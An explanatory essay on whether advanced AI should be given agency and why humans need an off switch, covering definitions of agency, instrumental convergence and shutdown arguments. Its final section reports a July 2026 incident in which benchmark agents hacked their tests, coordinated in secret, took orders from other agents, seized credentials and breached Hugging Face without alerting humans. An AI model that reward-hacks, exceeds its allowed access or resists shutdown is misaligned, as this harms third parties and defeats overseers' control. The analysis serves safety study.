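# Why an advanced AI system should not be given agency, and why humans must keep the ability to shut such systems down

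## The two claims and where they came from

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions over several steps to bring about some outcome. Given a task, such as fixing a bug in a program or booking a trip, it takes a first step, observes the result and goes on to the next without asking permission each time. Researchers use the word "agency" for the degree to which a system pursues outcomes on its own. A chatbot that answers one question and waits for another has much less agency. Agents are now a main product of the leading AI companies, and their spread has intensified an old dispute about how far people can control machines that act for themselves.

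That dispute centres on two claims. The first is that developers should not build a highly capable AI system to pursue goals in the world on its own. The second is that people must always be able to stop such a system once it is running. The same writers often defend both, but the claims rest on different reasoning, and a person can hold one without the other.

### How the claims relate

The case for withholding agency is that a system pursuing an outcome has a reason to get around obstacles, which can include people who might interrupt it. A system that only answers questions or makes predictions, without selecting its outputs for their effects on the world, has no outcome to protect and so lacks that reason. The ability to shut a system down matters later, if its goal turns out to be badly chosen or it has learned something other than what its developers intended (usually called misalignment).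 People then need a way to stop it before the damage grows.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, is the best-known advocate of the first claim. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that he told a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026 that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it to act. The two claims address the goal and the surroundings, but neither directly limits capability. Withholding agency removes the goal, and an off switch removes the opportunity to act. Security barriers and human monitoring also serve the second purpose, but Bengio called them necessary but insufficient, because a capable system might get past them by persuading a person to help.

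Most developers of leading models accept the second claim, that humans must keep the ability to shut advanced AI systems down, but reject the first, that such systems should not be given agency. Their position is coherent. Much of the work customers will pay for requires taking action, which a system that can only advise leaves to people. Developers can try to train good goals into an agent, limit its access and monitor it while it runs, and they can use the off switch for whatever those measures miss. But the two claims are linked. If a capable agent has a reason to avoid interruption, the off switch is least dependable in the systems that most need one. The parties disagree mainly about how strong that reason is and whether training can remove it.

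The reverse combination, with neither agents nor an off switch, has little to recommend it, because a system without goals can still give harmful answers and people can put it to harmful use. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a powerful AI system without agency, but they concede that a malicious user could turn it into an agent by doing little more than asking it questions in a loop. The way developers make these systems helps explain why this is so easy.

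### How a model becomes an agent

A current AI system is built around a language model, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Training changes these settings in two broad stages.

In the first stage, the model learns to imitate human text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training software adjusts the model's settings slightly to make the true continuation more probable. After enough repetitions across a vast body of writing, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It learns grammar and facts, and also patterns of argument and planning, because human writing is full of them. Bengio (2025) suggested in an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that it may also pick up typical human aims, including staying alive. He offered this as a plausible hypothesis for why some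 models have acted to preserve themselves in experiments.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and the attempt is scored by a person, a second model that predicts what people would approve of, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. The training software then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio compares the whole process to training an actor, who first learns to imitate people and then learns to please them. The second stage matters more for agency because it rewards the model for results rather than imitation. Developers choose the scoring rule, but they do not write a goal into the network, so a system that scores well in training may have learned some other aim that happened to earn the same scores.

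Even after both stages, a model can only take in text (or images) and return more of it. A scaffold turns the model into an agent. The scaffold is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and converts its outputs into actions. To repair a faulty program, for example, the scaffold sends the model a description of the fault and a list of permitted commands. The model returns a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the file's contents to the record so far, and calls the model again with the longer record. The model then returns an edit, and the scaffold applies it, runs the tests, and adds the failures to the record. The cycle continues until the model returns a message that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit.

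A system's affordances are the things it can do in the world, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. In this arrangement, they depend largely on what the scaffold will carry out, so the same model can be part of a cautious assistant or a far-reaching agent. This is also why the concession by Bengio and colleagues matters. Anyone can turn a good non-agentic predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back what happened.

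Stopping such an agent is usually simple. An operator ends the scaffold's process, so the model receives no further calls and the agent takes no further actions. This works as long as the agent has not already started something elsewhere, such as a program on another machine, and somebody notices in time that it should be stopped.

### From Turing to corrigibility

The off switch entered the discussion almost as soon as there were electronic computers. In a BBC talk first broadcast on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even if they could do this, he said, humans ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. In a second talk that year, he said that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control, as they do in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*,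 quotes both passages and reads them as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who feared for their standing, but holds that Turing sincerely thought such machines possible. Turing's remarks are more about human pride than about control. He assumed for the sake of argument that people could use the switch, and did not examine whether it would work.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out to refute the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. His evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was modest. Checkers programs that learned from the record of earlier games could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, using tactics nobody had foreseen.

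Wiener argued that a machine may work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands how it is going about it. The power to stop the machine is then not enough, because a person also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the nerves do not convey the position of the limbs. With a fast machine, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

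Nothing in the bottle factory resists its owner, so Wiener's case for worry does not depend on machines having a drive to survive, and it stands even if the later arguments about such drives fail. His conclusion also connects the two modern claims, because a system's goal matters more when people are less able to stop it. If people cannot effectively intervene once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. Wiener also doubted that a machine could be made obedient without losing some intelligence. He compared the problem to slavery, observing that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. As a general remedy, he proposed that human understanding of machines advance in step with their performance.

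Wiener did not explain why a machine would oppose being switched off. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings the following year, that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted".

There were two kinds of answer to this, corresponding to the two claims. One was to do without the agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation working on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool, which works out the best action and reports it, and an agent, which also carries it out. *Tools versus agents* reproduces his definitions. The other answer was to keep the agent and change how it responds to correction. Researchers at the Singularity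 Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this aim corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) pointed out that programmers could stop the AI systems of the day and modify them at will, but that a system of human-level intelligence or above might be able to resist attempts to "pull the plug".

### Bengio's turn and the situation in late 2026

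For another decade, few people took an interest in the case against building agents. Bengio brought it to a much larger audience, partly because of his standing in the field. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from November 2026, describes him as the most cited scientist alive and one of three "godfathers" of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Bengio said in the April 2025 talk that he had long known the arguments about AI risk but had not taken them seriously until ChatGPT arrived and he thought about what his children and grandchild might face.

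In that talk he reasoned by elimination. A system does great harm on purpose only if it has both the capability and the intention. Bengio thought it quite likely that nobody would halt the growth of capability, given the money and national rivalry behind it, so scientists should work on intention. He cited measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete, measured by the time a person would need, had doubled about every seven months over five years. He also said that every scenario he knew of in which people lose control of AI involves a system that seeks goals. It doesn't follow that nobody should build agents, since one could also try to build safer ones. Bengio and colleagues leave room for that. They want non-agentic systems to be the main line of development, and also to serve as a guardrail that separately checks the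 proposed actions of any agents society builds anyway. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that is trustworthy by design, and in September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars.

Companies, however, now sell their leading models as agents that work alone or in large groups, and the risks have begun to show in practice. According to AFP's report in The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of AI agents had carried out an unauthorised breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models, in July 2026. Bengio told AFP that autonomous action of this kind is the central threat.

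In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, he told members that agents from leading companies had recently acted against instructions, escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks. He named no company or incident, but said that many independent experts had validated the behaviour. He accused the companies of admitting to catastrophic risks while saying that competition leaves them no choice, and replied that "the race is not a law of nature".

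Bengio said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy, report security incidents, and carry liability insurance. He also wanted governments to license the most advanced systems as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. He spoke of AI that is "safe by design" and "demonstrably remains under our control", but he did not ask the Council to prohibit agents or mention off switches. A developer of agents could accept his wording in principle while disputing what would count as a demonstration.

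Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, addressed the same meeting, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), as did executives from Anthropic and Hugging Face. Governments disagreed more than the speakers did. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance. Nine days before the meeting, President Donald Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

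## What agency is, and how much of it a system has

Anyone who wants to withhold agency from AI systems has to define it, but the field has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that researchers have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still do. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises the user's absence. Anthropic emphasises control over method, describing agents as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent grade systems on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Most recent writers agree that agency comes in degrees, but they disagree about what to measure.

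### Affordances, goals and intelligence

The best-known case against agents uses a definition of agency from Bengio and colleagues, who start from decision theory, the study of choice. In the classical account, a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and preferences, expressed as numbers called utilities. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Real systems can only approximate this, so Bengio and colleagues require an agent to choose, but not perfectly. They divide the power to choose into three "pillars of agency", and a system can have more or less of each.

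Affordances determine which actions a system can choose from. A system that can send messages and spend money has more choices than one that can only move chess pieces. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, and a system with more of it can match its actions more precisely to its goals.

Goal-directedness, the remaining pillar, means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-ray images into healthy and diseased. It has no preference among its answers if its developers train it only to give accurate probabilities, because the data determine those answers. It gains a preference if they artificially give one category twice the weight of the other. A language model that has only learned to imitate text resembles the unweighted classifier, but reinforcement learning from human ratings typically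 gives it preferences. Observations don't determine what to prefer, so a goal is an arbitrary choice. To keep pursuing a goal, a system therefore needs some persistent internal state that records the choice.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars of agency (intelligence, goals and affordances) to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Developers could restrict intelligence, for instance by confining a system to driving a car, but they want to keep general intelligence and so prefer to remove goals and reduce affordances. Weakening one pillar should be enough, but they weaken two because they consider agency a matter of degree and think safety calls for redundancy.

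By this standard even a very slight preference counts, so a spam filter has a little goal-directedness if its makers would rather let junk through than lose real mail. The definition is therefore more useful for comparing systems, or for deciding what to reduce in one, than for separating agents from non-agents. It also provides no way for an outsider to find out what a trained network prefers.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

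In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. An opponent who takes the physical stance traces the electrical events inside the machine, while one who takes the design stance works through its program. The best chess programs of the day were already too complex to predict in either way, which left the intentional stance. An opponent who takes this stance assumes that the machine has certain goals and information, works out the most rational move given both, and expects that move.

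Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that having beliefs and desires is simply being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. He denied that this definition includes everything. A lectern can be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, but the description adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical method of prediction. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

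Dennett also showed how what the stance describes can come in degrees. A simple thermostat has perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", and someone could attach the same device, unaltered, to a water tank or a train. If an engineer gives it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it has many more "beliefs", and they fit fewer tasks other than heating a particular room.

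Behaviour can fit a goal well by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as a purpose-built plug, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

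They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends three times in four and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter then swaps the probabilities of the cheese's location and gives the mouse enough trials to learn of the change. Heading left is now the better choice, and a mouse that switches shows that it was acting for the sake of the outcome.

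The same method distinguishes ends from means. The mouse will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. But if the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it stands, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that its position was a means to the cheese.

Researchers now run related tests on language-model agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual approach as comparing an agent's actions with the best possible actions for a candidate goal. Its experiments first test the agent's ability, since an agent may miss a goal through lack of skill, and then vary the environment to see whether the agent's behaviour still tracks the goal. They also test whether the network's internal activity shows signs of the goal.

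### Two practical scales

Developers and regulators often need a measure that is simpler to apply. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control the model has over the steps a program takes.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
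| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the program's functions are for |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

As their title announces, Mitchell and colleagues oppose building systems at the top level, on the grounds that risk grows as people cede control.

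Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, look at the role left to the user. They imagine asking an agent, at each of five levels of autonomy, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and its computer stay the same at every level.

- **Operator.** The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand.
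- **Collaborator.** The two divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it or request changes but cannot take over.
- **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent to a consequential action.
- **Observer.** The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read its activity logs, and the only control left is an emergency off switch.

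*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these levels. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

The two scales can rate the same system very differently. Suppose a coding agent writes a script and runs it only after the user has read and approved it. By the table's wording, the agent is at or near the top level, because the model creates and executes new code. On Feng and colleagues' scale, its user is an approver at most, and perhaps a collaborator.

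### Capability, tools, autonomy and consciousness

Discussions of agents often confuse agency with other properties. Capability is the easiest to separate, because a developer can make a very capable system ask permission before every action and can let a mediocre one run alone on simple tasks. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, but the test they propose partly measures capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until the agent passes, and assigns an autonomy level based on how much help it needed. An agent could therefore score as highly autonomous just because it was skilled.

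Access to tools is not agency either. A payroll program can move millions of dollars, but it follows fixed instructions and chooses nothing. Feng and colleagues use "agency" more narrowly than Bengio and colleagues do, to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and this capacity depends heavily on tools. They use "autonomy" for the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user. They describe an agent that can call only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching. That agent has little agency but a great deal of autonomy, while a well-equipped agent that keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

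None of these definitions requires consciousness. Dennett treated the chess computer as having goals whether or not it was conscious. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define agency as observable behaviour that keeps steering towards a target despite obstacles, and deliberately leave out inner experience. Many philosophers have a stricter requirement, that an agent's mental states explain its actions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI systems are not known to have such states, and doubt that these systems have genuine agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers use much looser conditions for agency than people apply to one another. This doubt is reasonable but has little bearing on safety, because a machine that reliably gets around whatever blocks its target poses the same problem for people in its way whether or not it wants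 anything.

### Where the definitions disagree

A thermostat has all three pillars to a very small degree: a target temperature, one switch and almost no intelligence. But it has no agency by the causal test. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, and still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the network's settings stop changing, the network no longer adapts, although the training process would have.

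Chess engines are Dennett's model case, and Bengio and colleagues count them as goal-directed because they prefer winning to losing. The result of the causal test depends on how the engine works. An engine that searches through possible continuations, as AlphaZero does, would choose some different moves if a programmer changed the rules in the simulated game it searches. A fixed network that picks moves without searching would still choose the same moves after that change.

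A language model answering a single question has a great deal of intelligence and, after reinforcement learning, some preferences about its answers, but its only affordance is the text it returns. Mitchell and colleagues would call it a simple processor. The same model becomes a multi-step agent when it is placed in a scaffold with tools and a loop, without any change to the network. It can also pass the causal test without further training. Kenton and colleagues note that one can easily tell a human that an action now has different consequences. The same is true of a language model. If the record it is given shows that a command that used to copy files now deletes them, a competent model will stop using the command.

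The widest disagreement is over recommenders trained to win clicks. A recommender is the software that picks what a user sees next on a video or news site. It only returns a ranking for other software to display, so it is at the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. But critics fear that such systems nudge people towards extreme views, because people with those views are easier to predict and so easier to serve with content they will click. Tom Everitt and others proposed training the recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of on real clicks, and judged that this removed any incentive to shift the user's opinions.

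Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later showed that the remedy may fail. Developers commonly build the user model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would what the system learns to recommend. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on people, so by the causal test it would be influencing them in a goal-directed way. A regulator who examined only the running program would not detect this agency.

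Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that disagreements like these are unavoidable. Anyone measuring agency must first decide where the system ends, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Under some set of these choices, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency depend on the observer's perspective, rather than being an objective feature of a system.

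The objection does not show that agency can't be regulated. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet speed limits work because everyone measures speed against the road. A rule about agency could work the same way if it stated whether it covered the model alone, the model with its scaffold, or both together with the process that trained them.

### Three things "do not give it agency" can mean

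The central aim of Bengio and colleagues is an AI with no goals of its own. Their proposed Scientist AI would estimate probabilities without preferring any outcome. A model that has only learned to imitate text comes close to this, but a user can still build an agent around it with a written goal and a scaffold. The whole system then pursues that goal with tools, perhaps unsupervised, even though the model still has no goal of its own.

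A chat model that can only return text to a reader has almost no means of acting, even if reinforcement learning has given it strong preferences about how the reader responds. Removing every means of acting is hard, because text can itself influence people. A recommender system can only put a list on a screen, but that may be enough to change what its users believe.

**No unsupervised steps.** Mitchell and colleagues come closest to this reading, since they accept semi-autonomous systems if people retain some control. An agent with an ambitious goal and powerful tools meets the condition if a person approves each of its actions, while the harmless calculator agent running in the background fails it. The protection depends on the person's attention. Feng and colleagues warn that users may come to approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could gradually talk an inattentive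 user into approving risky actions. They leave open how to detect this.

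## The argument that a goal-pursuing system is dangerous

On any of these readings, the case for withholding agency depends on the claim that a capable agent may do great harm that nobody asked for. Its supporters usually reach this claim through four premises:

1. Training gives AI systems goals that nobody exactly specified.
2. For most goals, it is useful to stay in operation and to gain resources and control.
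3. A system with enough affordances will act on this.
4. If the system is capable enough, people cannot correct it afterwards.

If all four premises are true, anyone who builds such a system risks a permanent loss of human control. Doubts about the premises compound, so someone who gives the first an 80 per cent chance, and each later one an 80 per cent chance if those before it are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But supporters do not need certainty, since even a small chance of losing control permanently is a reason for caution. A critic therefore has to show that some premise is very unlikely, which is harder than showing that it is doubtful.

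### Goals that nobody specified

*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) traces unintended goals to both stages of training. In the first, the system learns to imitate human text and picks up the goals of the people who wrote it. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, completed tasks and responses that human raters approve of. Bengio considers approval a vague target. A response that flatters raters or hides information from them can score better than an honest one, so training may strengthen flattery and concealment even though no developer wanted either.

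Rewards stop when training ends, but the system continues to behave as if it were still receiving them. Bengio presents this account as a set of hypotheses. If they are right, misbehaviour could become more serious as capability grows, because a larger network trained for longer gets better at finding ways to earn reward, including ones its developers overlooked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains some direct evidence. During training, one agent had to recreate a software package. It found a flaw in the testing interface, used it to copy the original, and received a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the July breach and found that complex cheating of this sort became more common during the run, and that training had reinforced it.

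However, rewarding a system during training does not necessarily give it a goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward strengthens whatever the network was computing shortly before the reward arrived. The result could be a collection of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, with no single aim. The first premise would still apply, since nobody specified the habits either, and a habit of getting around obstacles can do damage. But the objection weakens the link to the later premises, because a system that cheats when it is stuck may have no long-term plans.

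Serious cases also seem to be rare. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching roughly 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and the company's model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records it flagged. The search found the four break-ins to outside systems that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

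The figure is reassuring about only one company and one kind of misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that in a broader survey, METR used internal models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped containment, and some tried to hide what they had done.

### Why different goals favour the same means

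Omohundro illustrated the second premise with a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Even without malice or a survival instinct, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, unless its designers take special precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to break into other machines to get more computing power, which would improve its play.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so people cannot count on a very intelligent system to want what they want. But his thesis of instrumental convergence holds that they can predict some of its behaviour without knowing its goal, because certain means serve nearly all goals. He listed preserving itself, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing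 better technology and acquiring more resources.

Both arguments were informal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to the next. A goal assigns a value to each state. They then ask what a perfect chooser would do under many goals.

A small example shows how the theorem works. A system can go left, to a state in which it is off for good, or right, to a junction from which it can reach a library, a factory or a garden and stay there. Its goal depends only on where it ends up. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. "Off" has the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other three states does in the remaining 18. A system that always chooses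 the best path therefore goes right under three-quarters of the goals, although none of them gives survival any special importance.

The reason is that every goal that favours the left path can be turned into one that favours the right. If "off" is best under a goal, swapping the values of "off" and "library" makes the library best, so the system goes right. Different goals remain different after the swap, so at least as many goals favour the right path as the left. The swap is possible because the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left, and more. Turner and colleagues prove that the result holds in every environment with the appropriate symmetry.

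They also define power exactly. Roughly, the power of a position is the best result a system can reach from it, averaged over many possible goals. If each end state's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such values. Seeking power, in this sense, means moving to positions that would serve many goals well.

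The theorem counts possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. If they succeed in training a system to prefer being off whenever someone asks, its goal is among the 6, and the other 18 are irrelevant. Real systems also do not always choose what best serves their goals, and Turner later objected to people using the theorem to predict what training would produce. Other theorems address shutdown directly, though the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much they show. Turner and colleagues did establish that a system does not need an unusual goal to avoid shutdown. A developer who gets the goal wrong in a way unrelated to shutdown therefore has no reason to assume that the system will be indifferent to being shut down.

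### Objections to instrumental convergence

Yann LeCun has long denied that intelligence brings a desire to survive or dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with these desires because evolution gave humans both. Animals that did not protect themselves left few descendants, and social animals gained from high rank. In their view, AI systems have no such history and so will have a survival instinct only if somebody builds one in.

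This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that machines will resemble people, but the chess robot needs no instinct. In an online debate that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If there is any chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and it can disable that person without penalty, then its best policy for getting the coffee includes disabling the person. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the robot's objective, and that its incentive to stay on would end once it had delivered the coffee.

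LeCun largely concedes the logic and relies on good design. His answer would be sufficient if developers wrote objectives down and systems then followed them. In current training, however, developers reward behaviour and must then find out what the network has learned, so the disagreement is again about the first premise.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenged the argument's logic in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He used decision theory to show that a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. The world continues after a system is shut down, and random desires may favour those futures as easily as ones in which the system is still running.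 Gallow concluded that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

The tendency to favour having more choices later could still produce much of the behaviour that worries people, because a system that is off makes no choices. Suppose that each path of the fork now leads to three possible outcomes. A system that stays on can pick the best of its three, whereas one that is off gets one of its three at random, each equally likely. The expected value of being off is therefore the average of those three. If a goal's values for the six outcomes are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, staying on is better under five-sixths of goals.

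That calculation does not refute Gallow's conclusion. It assumes that staying on has no downside for the agent, whereas a real system that resisted shutdown would risk failure and retaliation. A mild preference for staying on also falls far short of a plan to take control from humanity. The strength of the tendency in practice depends on what a system values and on the downsides of resisting, and neither can be determined by counting abstract goals.

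In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales, another philosopher, refuted a well-known argument that advanced AI systems must choose as though maximising expected utility. The argument begins with someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. That person will pay a little for each exchange and end up back at the start with less money. A capable system would presumably avoid such traps, and according to the argument, the only sure way to do so is to choose as though maximising expected utility. Bales showed that a system can avoid them in other ways, for example by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

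If Bales is right, capability alone does not turn a system into the perfect chooser the theorem describes. Supporters of the second premise can still make the weaker argument that developers train agents to complete long and difficult tasks, and that an agent that does this well must be good at finding means to ends. Researchers would then have to find out by observation whether such an agent seeks resources and control in particular.

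### The attack on Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of them using a research model it never meant to release. It intended them to work alone and without internet access, and it left out several safeguards it applies to its public products. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible.

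Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on the benchmark. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, taking over servers and obtaining some private data. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main wave quickly joined in.

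The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained the string, and they hoped to find clues about that software at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The labels, which the investigators had no time to check carefully, show an interest in the scoring software in 97 cases, in solutions in 89, and a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials in 66.

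OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. This behavior is the closest match to instrumental convergence. The agents gathered stolen credentials because credentials are useful for many purposes, even though nobody had rewarded them for holding any in that test.

The prediction that agents would try to preserve themselves was much less accurate. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One had a very large budget left but estimated its chances of success as near zero and decided that sacrificing itself was rational. This is consistent with Omohundro and Bostrom, who treat survival as only a means, which an agent gives up when something else serves its goal better. But it also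 shows that a system can pursue a goal very persistently while placing little weight on its own survival.

The agents' reasoning contains plenty of evidence that they knew the attack was outside their task. Some withdrew for that reason. One agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a dataset, a second vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But such concerns seldom changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

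OpenAI blames cheating for reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. The last suggests a more ordinary explanation than a drive for power. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and agents may have treated messages from unfamiliar agents as legitimate instructions. In one case an agent stopped because it thought breaking into Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead.

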